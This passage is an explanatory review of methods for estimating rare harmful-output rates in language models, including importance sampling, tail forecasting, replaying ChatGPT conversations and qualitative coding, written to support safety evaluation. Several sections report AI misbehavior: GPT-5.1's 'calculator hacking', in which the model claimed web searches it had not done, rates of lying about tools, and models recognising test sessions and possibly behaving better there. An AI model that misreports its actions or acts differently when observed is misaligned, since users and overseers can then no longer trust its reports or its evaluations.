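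Even with a 20-fold reduction in sample size, comparing two models to detect a drop in elicitation probability from 0.01% to 0.005% would still take about 23,500 responses per model, down from 470,000. The evaluator would also need a suitable failure-prone model for each version of the target, because an intervention that changes how the target writes may make the previous failure-prone model a poor match.

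### Why uneven weights are dangerous

Importance sampling can give badly wrong estimates when the failure-prone model fails in different ways from the target. Suppose the target still fails 0.01% of the time, but only a fifth of its failures are blunt instructions and the rest are harmful stories. The failure-prone model writes blunt instructions 20% of the time and harmful stories only 0.004% of the time. Each instruction then has a weight of 0.0001, while each story has a weight of 2.

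In 500 responses, the evaluator would usually find about 100 blunt instructions and no stories. The estimate would be 0.002%, a fifth of the true value, and its standard error would be misleadingly small because all the observed weights are equal. About one time in 50, a story would appear and raise the estimate to roughly 0.4%, 40 times the true value. Over many repetitions the estimates would average to the true value, but almost all of them would be far from it.

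Long responses make uneven weights more likely. The weight of a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences compound. A 200-token response with an average ratio of 0.99 has a weight of 0.13, while one with an average of 0.97 has a weight of 0.002. The first response would count about 59 times as much as the second.

Angell and colleagues note that making the second model more prone to failure produces more harmful responses to count, but also makes that model less like the target and the weights less even. They used a tenth of the requests to choose among several versions of the second model, and the chosen version had the smallest error for every target model they tested.

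Their comparison with ordinary sampling cannot check the smallest estimates, because it leaves out requests for which 10,000 ordinary responses contained no failures. One estimate for Phi-4 was about five failures in a trillion responses, so seeing one would take around 200 billion ordinary responses on average. That estimate could be right, or the failure-prone model could have missed the main way Phi-4 fails on that request.

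### Rewording the request

With estimates that took less compute, Angell and colleagues could test how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model, Grok-3, reword each of 309 StrongREJECT requests in 25 ways, without trying to get around refusals. The estimated probability of a harmful response often changed by several orders of magnitude. For 100 of the requests, they then sampled 100 new responses from Llama-3.1-8B to the original and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. At least one response was harmful for 11% of the originals and 61% of these rewordings.

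Lucky estimates can't explain the increase, because the responses were new. An elicitation probability measured on one wording is therefore a poor guide to the probability for other wordings. But a typical rewording may be no more dangerous than the original, since the comparison was between one original and the worst of 25 alternatives.

A developer may want to know how bad the worst of many future prompts will be. If one prompt in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 10%, the formula used for spot-checks gives a 63% chance that 1,000 new prompts will include at least one such prompt.

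Angell and colleagues tested this by using 30% of their 7,725 rewordings to predict the worst results among the rest. The predictions were close, but the random split put rewordings of the same request in both groups, which makes the task easier than predicting results for new subjects. The method also can't predict elicitation probabilities higher than any in the evaluation set.

### Extrapolating from the ten worst prompts

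Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict those higher values. They estimate the elicitation probability of every prompt in a test, look at how the largest values grow with the number of prompts, and assume the pattern continues.

The method converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

*ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*),

which rises with *p*. Among the most dangerous prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. If *ψ* is the score that one prompt in *n* exceeds, then

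ln(1/*n*) = *aψ* + *b*.

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. They then solve for the score at a larger *n*, *ψ* = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*, and convert it back into a probability.

An example with two points instead of ten shows how this works. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ and the highest is 10⁻⁴. One prompt in 100 then reaches at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴. A tenfold increase in prompts therefore multiplies the exponent by two-thirds, from −6 to −4. If the line continues, the exponent will be −2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and −1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then fail about 1.7% of the time, although no prompt in the test failed more than 0.01% of the time.

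Small errors in the test can change the forecast a lot. If the highest elicitation probability had been 0.003% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 0.3% instead of 1.7%. Fitting ten points reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which prompts happen to be in the test.

They checked the method on Claude models from 2024 with requests for dangerous information. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all sizes, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250.

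Some forecasts were off by much more than the average error. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If this figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. The method's forecasts were too low in only 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so it erred more often on the cautious side.

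Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because evaluators can calculate it in a single pass through the model, without sampling. This understates how often a prompt elicits the harmful information, since the model can express it in many other words. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a relevant keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. But with 100 responses, an evaluator can't measure a nonzero elicitation probability below 1%, so this result provides little evidence about much rarer failures.

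The individual probabilities also give the chance of at least one failure when each prompt receives one response. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 0.001% chance of producing a failure, the chance of at least one is 63%. Forecasts of this quantity from 1,000 prompts were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude on average.

All of these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts. Attackers who adapt to the model would break that assumption, and so would users who find new uses for it.

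### Underestimates and overestimates

Underestimating a failure rate tenfold may lead a developer to release a dangerous model, while overestimating it tenfold may only cause a delay. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) show that the best estimation method can depend on how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate.

They score an estimate *e* of a true probability *r* with the integral

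∫ (*t* − *r*)/(*t* + *ε*)^*α* d*t*, from *r* to *e*.

Lower scores are better, and reporting the true probability gives the lowest score. The constant *α* sets the relative penalty for the two kinds of error, and the tiny constant *ε* keeps the score finite when the estimate is zero.

Setting *α* and *ε* to 0 gives squared error, which is common but works poorly for rare failures. It penalizes a tenfold overestimate 100 times as much as a tenfold underestimate, and it penalizes an estimate of zero no more than an estimate of twice the true value. A method that always returned zero could therefore look good. At an *α* of 1.5, the two tenfold errors receive about the same penalty, and at 2, the penalty for the underestimate is 4.8 times as large.

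The researchers compared several methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a language model's top choice across random inputs. The models had only one, two or four layers, and the true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The researchers calculated the reference values from about 4.3 billion random inputs. An event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times in that many inputs, so the reference values for the rarest events are rough.

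Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it never found an input that produced them. This version searched over inputs, whereas Angell and colleagues sampled responses to a fixed prompt, so the result doesn't carry over directly. But both methods still miss any failure they never sample.

Parulekar and Liu's method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, an event with a probability of one in a billion can be split into nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance once the previous steps have happened. The method gradually moves the model's internal activations towards those that produce the token. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, it did best on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, an older method did best because its estimates tended to be too high.

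Before comparing methods, an evaluator should therefore decide how bad an underestimate would be. The ranking may not hold for harmful responses from large models, because a single token in a four-layer model is a much simpler target.

### Comparing tails when the means are equal

Two models can have the same mean toxicity score while one has worse extreme outputs. Some researchers look for such differences by estimating the tail index, which describes how quickly high scores become rarer as they increase. A larger index means extreme scores are more common relative to moderately high ones.

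Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, tested whether the tail index adds anything to two simpler measures, the mean score and the average of the worst tenth of scores. Four open models each completed 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and Detoxify scored the completions. A pair of models counted as evidence for the tail index only if the two simpler measures were nearly equal and the tail indices clearly differed. None of the six pairs met both conditions.

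Several results looked less convincing after further checks. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs appeared to raise its tail index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The pilot estimates used only the top 5% of scores, or 100 outputs per condition. By the paper's formula, the standard error of the difference was about 0.25, so the 0.28 increase could have been due to chance.

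Detoxify's scale also distorted the estimates. Its scores can't exceed 1, so very toxic outputs pile up just below that limit. The tail indices first suggested that extreme scores were unusually common, but they no longer did after Zhou converted the scores to log-odds. One pair then seemed to differ, but only at the cutoff that kept the top 3% of scores.

This is weak evidence that tails never differ in shape. Only one pair of models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, matched on both simpler measures. Their tail indices differed by 0.095, just under the minimum of 0.10 that Zhou set in advance, and the test would have less than a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of exactly 0.10.

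For most toxicity tests, the mean score and the average of the worst tenth of scores are probably enough. The two are closely related near the floor. In Zhou's pilot, the unaltered Qwen model had a mean score of 0.0027 and an average of 0.0206 in the worst tenth, so that tenth accounted for about three-quarters of the mean.

Jones and colleagues assume the shape of the tail instead of estimating it. This requires less data, but the forecast will be wrong if the assumption is. Zhou's corrected tail indices were fairly close to the assumed shape, but those indices describe toxicity scores, not elicitation probabilities.

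### Replaying real conversations

The methods so far measure risk on chosen or generated prompts. OpenAI has tried to estimate failure rates in actual use before releasing a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next response. Their forecast is the share of responses with a given problem. After the release, they apply the same scorer to real conversations and compare the two rates.

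The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 models between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracks 20 categories of misbehavior, including hateful content and false claims about having used a tool. In real use of GPT-5.4, the rates ranged from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 turns, or about 0.002% to 0.3%. The table shows some of these rates.

| Category | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
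|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |

All figures are per 100,000 turns. They depend on a judge model's labels, so even a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 would add 10 to each figure.

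Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts with OpenAI's usual test, which uses difficult real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among categories of forbidden content whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replaying conversations correctly predicted a rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the difficult prompts. When smaller changes are included, replaying conversations was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16.

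The gap between 92% and 54% comes from five cases. In three of them, all concerning extremism, the older test was at its floor because no model produced an unsafe response to the difficult prompts. The test therefore predicted no change, while the rate in real use rose, fell and rose again. However, the sample is small, and five discordant cases that all favor the same method give an exact McNemar *p*-value of 0.063.

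Forecasts of the actual rates were less successful. Across three releases, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of that could reflect some categories always being more common than others. A tougher baseline is to assume that GPT-5.4 would have the same rates as GPT-5.2. The replay was closer than this baseline in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better (*p* = 0.66).

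That overall score depends mostly on the common categories. The replay correctly forecast a large rise in lying about tools but forecast a fall in fabricated facts when the rate rose, and the effects of these two forecasts on the score almost cancelled out. The replay did better than assuming no change in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. But assuming no change is bound to do badly on categories picked because they changed, and a developer doesn't know in advance which categories will change.

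Some of the forecasts were also made after release. The researchers registered a first set in March 2026, then improved their method after GPT-5.4 was out and registered new forecasts in April, before looking at the outcomes. Later corrections to the baselines made the replay look somewhat worse in both comparisons.

### Finding new kinds of failure

A replay can also reveal misbehavior that nobody thought to test for. Williams and colleagues used a model to search conversations for new problems. They assumed the search would find any problem with at least ten examples in the sample, and calculated the lowest rate at which a problem could occur and still be found. With about 700,000 real turns from GPT-5.4, that rate was 2.86 per 100,000.

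At that rate, the sample would contain 20 examples on average, and the chance of fewer than ten would be 0.5%. The researchers chose 0.5% to keep the overall chance of a miss below 5% for up to ten new problems. If the search could detect a problem from a single example, the rule of three would give a limit of about 0.4 per 100,000. The search found no new kind of misbehavior in GPT-5.4's conversations.

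Williams and colleagues know of only one significant new misbehavior in ChatGPT from this period, "calculator hacking", which appeared with GPT-5.1. The model used its browser tool as a calculator but acted as though it had searched the web. They found that a replay would have revealed this before GPT-5.1's release. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, found in hindsight.

The same behavior later produced the largest forecasting error. For GPT-5.4, the replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The replay had predicted a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate more than tripled.

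To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, so any difference from its real rates had to come from the replay itself, not from changes in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from the replay. Without them, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main problem was a difference between the replay software and the software behind ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed it.

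Tool results are hard to reproduce because they depend on websites, files and other things that change. In a separate test on OpenAI employees' coding sessions, another model imitated the tools, with access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and past tool results. When a model was shown a real and a simulated session and asked which was real, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. This suggests that the replay is realistic, but it doesn't prove that failure rates will match.

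Replayed conversations are also harder to recognise as tests. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 identified at least 98.9% of traditional test sessions as tests, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a near-zero failure rate on a traditional test may understate how often the model fails in real use.

### Using public conversations

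Outside evaluators don't have access to ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The resulting rates differed from those in real use by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Ranking two models by their WildChat rates correctly identified the one with the lower rate in real use in 63.9% of cases, modestly better than chance.

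Some of this error is unavoidable with 100,000 conversations. GPT-5.4's real rate for self-harm content is 3.7 per 100,000, so a sample of that size would contain about four examples. Hate is more common, at 39 per 100,000, but detecting a halving of that rate with 80% power would still take about 120,000 conversations per model.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Without it, the average error for deception and similar misbehavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. The results may also be less accurate for other companies' models, because WildChat consists of conversations with older OpenAI models.

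### What each method requires

The table compares the methods. The rates in the last column measure different things, so a lower number doesn't necessarily mean a better method.

| Method | Access needed | Main assumption | Lowest rate reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Many responses from the model | The scorer almost never raises false alarms | 0.03% for one prompt, as an upper bound after 10,000 clean responses |
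| Importance sampling | The model's weights | The failure-prone model fails in the same ways as the target | About 0.01% for one prompt, with lower estimates unchecked |
| Tail extrapolation | Response probabilities, or many responses per prompt | Future prompts resemble the test, and the line continues | The worst prompt in 90,000, forecast from 900 |
| Deployment simulation | Real conversations and realistic tools | Users and tools behave as they did before | About 0.003% of turns for a new kind of failure |

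An evaluator who can only send prompts to a model can use repeated sampling or replay public conversations. If the model's weights are open, importance sampling is worth trying first on prompts with elicitation probabilities of around 0.1%, where ordinary sampling can still check the estimate. A developer can use all four methods.

Developers can also combine these methods. Jones and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a more efficient way to estimate the elicitation probabilities that their forecasts need. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of 1 million. They propose replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for the uneven sampling, as in a stratified test. That would help only if the developer can tell which conversations are risky.

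## What reading the outputs shows that the average does not

Even an accurate failure rate doesn't show what the failures contain. Two models that each produce five harmful outputs per 1,000 have the same toxicity rate, but one may only repeat swear words from its prompts while the other calls for violence against a minority. Evaluators can find such differences through qualitative review, the systematic reading of outputs to describe what changed.

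The table gives an invented example, in which a scorer flags five of 1,000 outputs from each model.

| Flagged output | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeats a swear word from the prompt | Compares immigrants to vermin, in polite language |
| 2 | Repeats a swear word from the prompt | Blames immigrants for a crime and urges revenge |
| 3 | Calls a fictional character an idiot | Suggests ways to drive immigrants out of a town |
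| 4 | Refuses a request and insults the user | Gives usable instructions for making a poison |
| 5 | Strings swear words together without meaning | Refuses a request and insults the user |

Both rates are 0.5%, but most developers would much rather release Model A. Its outputs are less severe and mostly have no real target, and one is incoherent. Model B's worst outputs are calm, so a scorer trained on rude comments might score them as milder than Model A's.

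This doesn't yet show that Model B has a particular problem with immigrants. If these ten outputs were split at random into two groups of five, the three about immigrants would land in the same group one time in six. Reading outputs is a good way to find what to measure next, but neither reading nor counting a handful of failures can establish a difference between models.

### Zero toxicity from a model that can no longer write

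Coherence is the easiest of these properties to overlook. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, for example, one model had a toxicity rate of zero but was incoherent. The study compared a model's activations on toxic and neutral prompts, then edited the weights of the layers that differed most to suppress the difference. Two safety classifiers, LlamaGuard and PolyGuard, scored the outputs.

The researchers also measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts ordinary text. At a perplexity of 22, the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among 22 equally likely ones. The table shows five of the edits, all to the layers' feed-forward components.

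| Model | Layers edited | Edit strength | Unsafe by LlamaGuard | Unsafe by PolyGuard | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 2 | 0.4% to 0.0% | 28.2% to 24.8% | 29.9 to 30.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 5 | 2.2% to 1.0% | 37.8% to 32.2% | 22.2 to 24.8 |
| TinyLlama | 10 | 2 | 4.4% to 3.0% | 44.6% to 29.8% | 17.6 to 19.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 10 | 5 | 2.6% to 2.6% | 44.8% to 38.2% | 18.2 to 35.8 |
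| Llama 3.2 3B | 10 | 20 | 2.2% to 0.0% | 39.8% to 0.0% | 22.2 to 9,297 |

In the last row, both classifiers give a rate of zero, but the edited Llama has a perplexity above 9,000. An edit of the same size raised Gemma's perplexity from 29.9 to 1,745 and its PolyGuard rate by 21 points. Broken text can therefore raise or lower a toxicity rate, depending on the model and the scorer.

The paper calls the first row its best case because Gemma's LlamaGuard rate fell to zero. All the percentages are multiples of 0.2%, so they are probably shares of 500 outputs, which would mean Gemma went from two unsafe outputs to none. If the edit had no effect, two unsafe outputs would still both come from the same version of the model half the time. Gemma's PolyGuard rate also fell, but only by about 1.2 standard errors. TinyLlama's drop of 14.8 points on PolyGuard is much better evidence that an edit worked.

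The classifiers gave conflicting results for edits to the attention components, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. LlamaGuard showed an improvement, but PolyGuard flagged more outputs as unsafe, with a rise of 4.6 points for TinyLlama and 3.6 for Llama. The researchers attribute the conflict to the models refusing more often after these edits, since PolyGuard penalises refusals and evasive answers and LlamaGuard does not.

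That may be right, but it is a claim about what the outputs contain, and the study used no human judgments. Someone could check it with fairly little work by reading a sample. For the unedited Llama, PolyGuard flagged at least 178 outputs that LlamaGuard passed, again assuming 500 in total. If a person read a random 50 of these and found that 40 were refusals, the 95% interval for the share of refusals would run from 67% to 89%. Reading the edited model's outputs in the same way would show whether the share had grown, and whether the text in the last row of the table is as incoherent as its perplexity suggests.

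### Two Reddit communities

Scorers can also disagree because they measure different kinds of harm. *Measuring Misogyny in Natural Language Generation* (2023) fine-tuned two language models, each on posts from a different Reddit community of incels (self-described involuntary celibates). The communities differed mainly in how misogynistic they were. A general toxicity classifier could not meaningfully tell the two models' outputs apart, but scoring them with a list of misogynistic terms compiled by feminist researchers revealed the known difference between the communities.

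A general toxicity classifier can miss a difference in the kinds of toxic output two models produce because it counts all kinds together. Suppose two models each produce 50 toxic outputs per 1,000, of which 30 are misogynistic for one model and 10 for the other. Both have a toxicity rate of 5%, although one produces three times as many misogynistic outputs.

The result supports the paper's argument that a general classifier is a poor measure of misogyny, but the paper calls its results preliminary and acknowledges that simple word lists also have limits. The communities' reputations are good evidence about the training data but only indirect evidence about what each model wrote.

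General toxicity and misogyny often occur together in posts written by people. *The Evolution of the Manosphere Across the Web* (2020) found that two communities, Incels and MGTOW (Men Going Their Own Way), scored well above most of the others it studied on both a toxicity score and a misogyny word list. Results for a third, The Red Pill, were mixed. A general classifier may therefore be good enough to find the most hostile groups but still miss a change in one kind of hostility, which is usually what evaluators are looking for when scores are near the floor.

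### When the rate stays flat and the responses change

OpenAI's work on safe completions is probably the closest recent example of outputs changing in content while the failure rate stays flat. This training method judges the model's answer instead of the user's apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) compared a model trained this way with an otherwise matched model trained to refuse. Each model wrote four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, or about 36,000 responses per model. A reasoning model labelled every response as safe or unsafe, and human reviewers also took part in the evaluation.

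The two models were about equally safe on clearly malicious prompts. The researchers report that the remaining failures after safe-completion training were less severe. They also found that safety improved on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses.

The training method makes the reduction in severity plausible. Each response receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. For example, a detailed answer that mildly breaks the rules might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, for a reward of 0.36. A general answer within the rules, with a helpfulness of 0.5 and a safety score of 1, earns 0.5, while a severe violation with a safety score of 0 earns nothing however helpful it is. Training therefore rewards making a bad answer less bad even when it doesn't become safe, an improvement that a yes-or-no safety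 label doesn't record.

The "harmless" label also hides differences among safe responses. OpenAI's older model o3 gave full electrical details when a user asked a technical question about igniting fireworks material from a distance. It refused in one sentence when the user worded the request more suspiciously. GPT-5 withheld the details when asked the technical version, but pointed to the relevant safety standards and offered to draft a checklist for choosing equipment. Both refusals would count as harmless, but a professional who runs firework displays would find GPT-5's much more useful. One pair of prompts can't show how common this difference is.

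OpenAI designed the method, wrote the policy that defines a violation, and ran the comparison, so it would be valuable for someone outside the company to read the failures. Publishing the number of failures at each severity level alongside the overall rate would also help.

A flat score can also hide a change for the worse. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) tested defences against harmful fine-tuning, in which an attacker trains a model on harmful examples. Refusals fell substantially under every defence, but a keyword-based harm score fell for two of the defended models and stayed the same for a third. The paper rightly does not treat this as evidence of safety, since a harmful answer may contain none of the listed words. It relies mainly on OpenAI's moderation score and reports the refusal rate alongside it.

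*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) scored a small Llama model after each pass through ordinary instruction, maths and science data. One scorer measured whether responses were harmful and the other whether they complied with the request. The two scores sometimes moved in opposite directions, which can happen when a model stops refusing but answers badly. Averaging the scores would hide both changes, but reading a few dozen responses from before and after would probably show why they happened.

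### Choosing what to read

A useful review starts with a random sample of outputs, which should include both those the scorer passed and those it flagged.

Suppose an evaluator gives two models the same 10,000 prompts, and the scorer flags 50 outputs from each model, all on different prompts. For each of these 100 prompts, readers should see both models' responses, including the one the scorer passed. The evaluator then adds 150 prompts drawn at random from those where the scorer flagged neither response, which makes 250 pairs to read. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, readers can't mistake a difference in subject for a difference between models.

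This is a stratified sample, so the evaluator has to weight the two groups before reporting any rate. To check how much harm the scorer missed, the evaluator would need to read many more unflagged outputs.

Readers who know which model is supposed to be safer may judge its outputs more kindly. The evaluator should therefore remove model names, randomize the order within each pair, and mix pairs with flagged outputs among the others. Style can still reveal the model, for instance if one always answers in bullet points. To test for this, the evaluator can ask readers to guess which model wrote each response. With 250 pairs, random guessing would usually give about 110 to 140 correct answers. A reader who scores 180 isn't effectively blind, and the report should mention it.

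### Writing the codes and measuring agreement

Next the evaluator writes a coding scheme, a fixed list of questions with defined answers that readers apply to every output. Ideally the evaluator drafts the scheme on a separate batch, because readers will find that some definitions don't work. The scheme below would cover the differences between Models A and B.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
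| What kind of harm is it? | None, insult, profanity, threat, sexual content, harmful instructions, other |
| How severe is it? | 1 (harmless) to 5 (severely harmful) |
| Who is the target? | Nobody, the user, a particular person, a group (named in the notes) |
| Could someone act on it? | No, only in general terms, yes in detail |
| Where did the harm come from? | Already in the prompt, added by the model |
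| What does the response do? | Answers, answers in part, refuses, refuses and offers an alternative, only continues the prompt, makes no sense, is empty |
| What is the tone? | Hostile, neutral, friendly |
| Anything else? | Free notes |

The severity scale follows *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), which had a judge model rate each response in the context of its prompt. Each level needs a written example so that different readers give the same output the same score. Evaluators should also report how many outputs reached each level, because an average severity of 1.02 could mean one catastrophic output in 200 or four very mild ones.

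Two people then code every output without consulting each other. If they agree only about as often as chance would produce, the codes describe the readers more than the outputs. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the share of outputs on which the two readers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each code. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

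Rare codes need this correction because the many outputs that neither reader marks can push simple agreement close to 100%, even when the readers disagree about which outputs fit the code. Suppose that among the 500 outputs, both readers mark the same eight as threats, and each marks four others that the other reader doesn't. They agree on 492 outputs, or 98.4%. Each uses the code on 2.4% of outputs, so chance alone would give 95.3% agreement, and kappa is only 0.66. If one reader had marked 12 threats and the other none, they would still agree on 97.6% of outputs, but kappa would be zero.

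When a code is this rare, the raw counts are also worth reporting, because kappa depends on very few outputs. For severity, weighted kappa treats a disagreement between 4 and 5 as smaller than one between 1 and 5. The readers can agree on a final code after discussion, but the published agreement should be calculated from their original answers. If agreement is poor, the evaluator should rewrite the definition and try it on new outputs.

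The final report should give the number of outputs read, how the evaluator chose them, who read them, the agreement on each code and the count for each answer. Without the number read, a reader can't tell whether "we observed no threats" is based on five outputs or five thousand.

### A published protocol

Zhang and colleagues used a similar scheme to review some of the toxic outputs in their study of base and instruction-tuned models. They recorded the category of toxicity, its severity (low, moderate or high), whether it was general or aimed at someone specific, and whether it depended on the prompt. They put any other observations in a notes column. The scheme is sensible, and other evaluators could reuse it with few changes.

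Their use of it shows why the other steps matter. They describe the outputs as arbitrarily chosen from those with a Perspective score of at least 0.7, and print ten in two tables. They don't report a second reader, a measure of agreement or the total number read. The tables also don't record which model wrote each output, so readers can't use them to compare the base models with the tuned ones.

The paper codes all ten outputs as dependent on the prompt and presents this as the most consistent pattern. But all ten prompts already contained vulgar or insulting language, so the sample can't show how often a model becomes abusive without provocation. The paper also concludes that severity appears arbitrary, though eight of the ten outputs are rated high in severity and none is rated low, as one would expect after selecting for high scores.

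Some of the codes are hard to match with the printed text. One response about pop songs and the colour blue is coded as a highly severe insult with profanity, although it contains neither. The table may leave out part of the response, or the code may describe the prompt. A second reader would probably have caught the problem. In another case, the model insulted the user and then declined to continue the conversation. The notes record the insult but not the refusal, because the coding scheme has no category for refusals.

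Reading even a few outputs can help check the numbers. For *TamperBench* (2026), researchers read ten responses to harmful requests from each of several models, before and after further training meant to weaken their safeguards. They sorted the responses into six types, including refusals, direct replies and incoherent text. The base version of Mistral often wrote nonsense before the training and coherent, direct replies after it. Some of a measured rise in harmfulness could therefore come from a model learning to answer coherently.

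The researchers acknowledge that their sample is small. If a response type makes up 20% of a model's outputs, ten randomly chosen responses will include no examples of it about 11% of the time. Reading ten responses can show that a problem exists, but it is a poor way to estimate how common the problem is.

### Vivid examples and chosen quotations

One shocking output can influence a reader more than a hundred dull ones. In the invented table, the instructions for making a poison deserve attention, but they would probably dominate any discussion of Model B, even though Model A might have given a similar answer to the same prompt on another try. Fraser and colleagues print two different responses from the same fine-tuned model to the same prompt, and either one alone would have misrepresented the model. When a single output seems important, the evaluator should sample that prompt again, perhaps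 100 times from each model, before attributing the behavior to one of them.

Quotations in papers cause a related problem, because authors choose which ones to print. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) presents examples from Mistral 7B with and without a method for suppressing toxicity, and calls them representative. In all of them, the method removes the toxic wording and keeps the text fluent. The paper concludes that the examples support its quantitative findings.

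Hand-picked examples show what a success looks like, which a percentage can't, but they add little evidence about how often the method succeeds. If it failed on a third of prompts, five randomly chosen examples would all be successes only 13% of the time, but an author choosing from a thousand prompts could easily find five successes. Printing a random selection next to the hand-picked examples would remove most of the doubt about whether they are typical, especially if the authors fixed the random order before looking at the outputs.

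Even honest, blinded readers will find patterns that chance produced. Suppose a reader describes the ten flagged outputs from Models A and B by a dozen features, such as subject, tone, length or grammatical form, each of which applies to three outputs. Even if the models are identical, each feature has a one-in-six chance of appearing in only one model's outputs, so the reader should expect about two of the dozen to seem unique to one model. People are also good at inventing reasons for such patterns.

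Even when readers are blinded and agree with each other, they can still mistake a chance pattern for a tendency of the model, because the pattern does exist in the sample. Two readers can agree that all three outputs about immigrants came from Model B and both be wrong about what the model will do next.

### From an observation to a counted category

The remedy is to turn the observation into a category and count how many outputs fall into it, using only outputs that did not lead to the observation. For Model B, the category might be "degrades immigrants or encourages harm to them". The definition has to specify in advance how to classify borderline cases, such as a response that quotes a racist speech to criticise it.

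The size of the new sample depends on how common the category is. In the first reading, there were three cases in 1,000 outputs from Model B and none from Model A. If the true rates are 0.3% and 0.1%, an evaluator would need about 7,800 new outputs per model for 80% power, according to the formula for comparing two rates. Reading that many takes a long time, but prompts that mention immigration would probably raise both rates. If both rose tenfold, to 3% and 1%, about 770 outputs per model would be enough. Testing ten such categories with a Bonferroni correction would take about 1,300 per model.

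The result would apply only to prompts about immigration, so it couldn't replace the overall toxicity rate, but it would still test the difference that a reader noticed in the outputs. If Model B produced 23 such outputs in 770 and Model A produced 8, the difference would be statistically significant, and a developer would know which behavior to work on.

Common features are much easier to confirm. Suppose that readers of 60 pairs notice one model scolding the user in nine responses and the other in three. Those rates are 15% and 5%, and detecting a difference that large would take about 140 new outputs per model. The true difference is probably smaller, though, since the readers noticed this feature because it stood out. It is safer to plan for 10% against 5%, which takes about 430 outputs per model. Qualitative review is worth the effort near the floor partly because a change in tone or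 refusal style may affect a tenth of all outputs even when toxic outputs are too rare to measure a change in their rate.

Evaluators sometimes count with word lists, which takes little effort but needs checking. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020) used about 1,300 misogynistic terms to track posts in The Red Pill. The researchers read 100 posts that contained at least one term and judged 87 of them to be misogynistic (95% interval: 79% to 92%).

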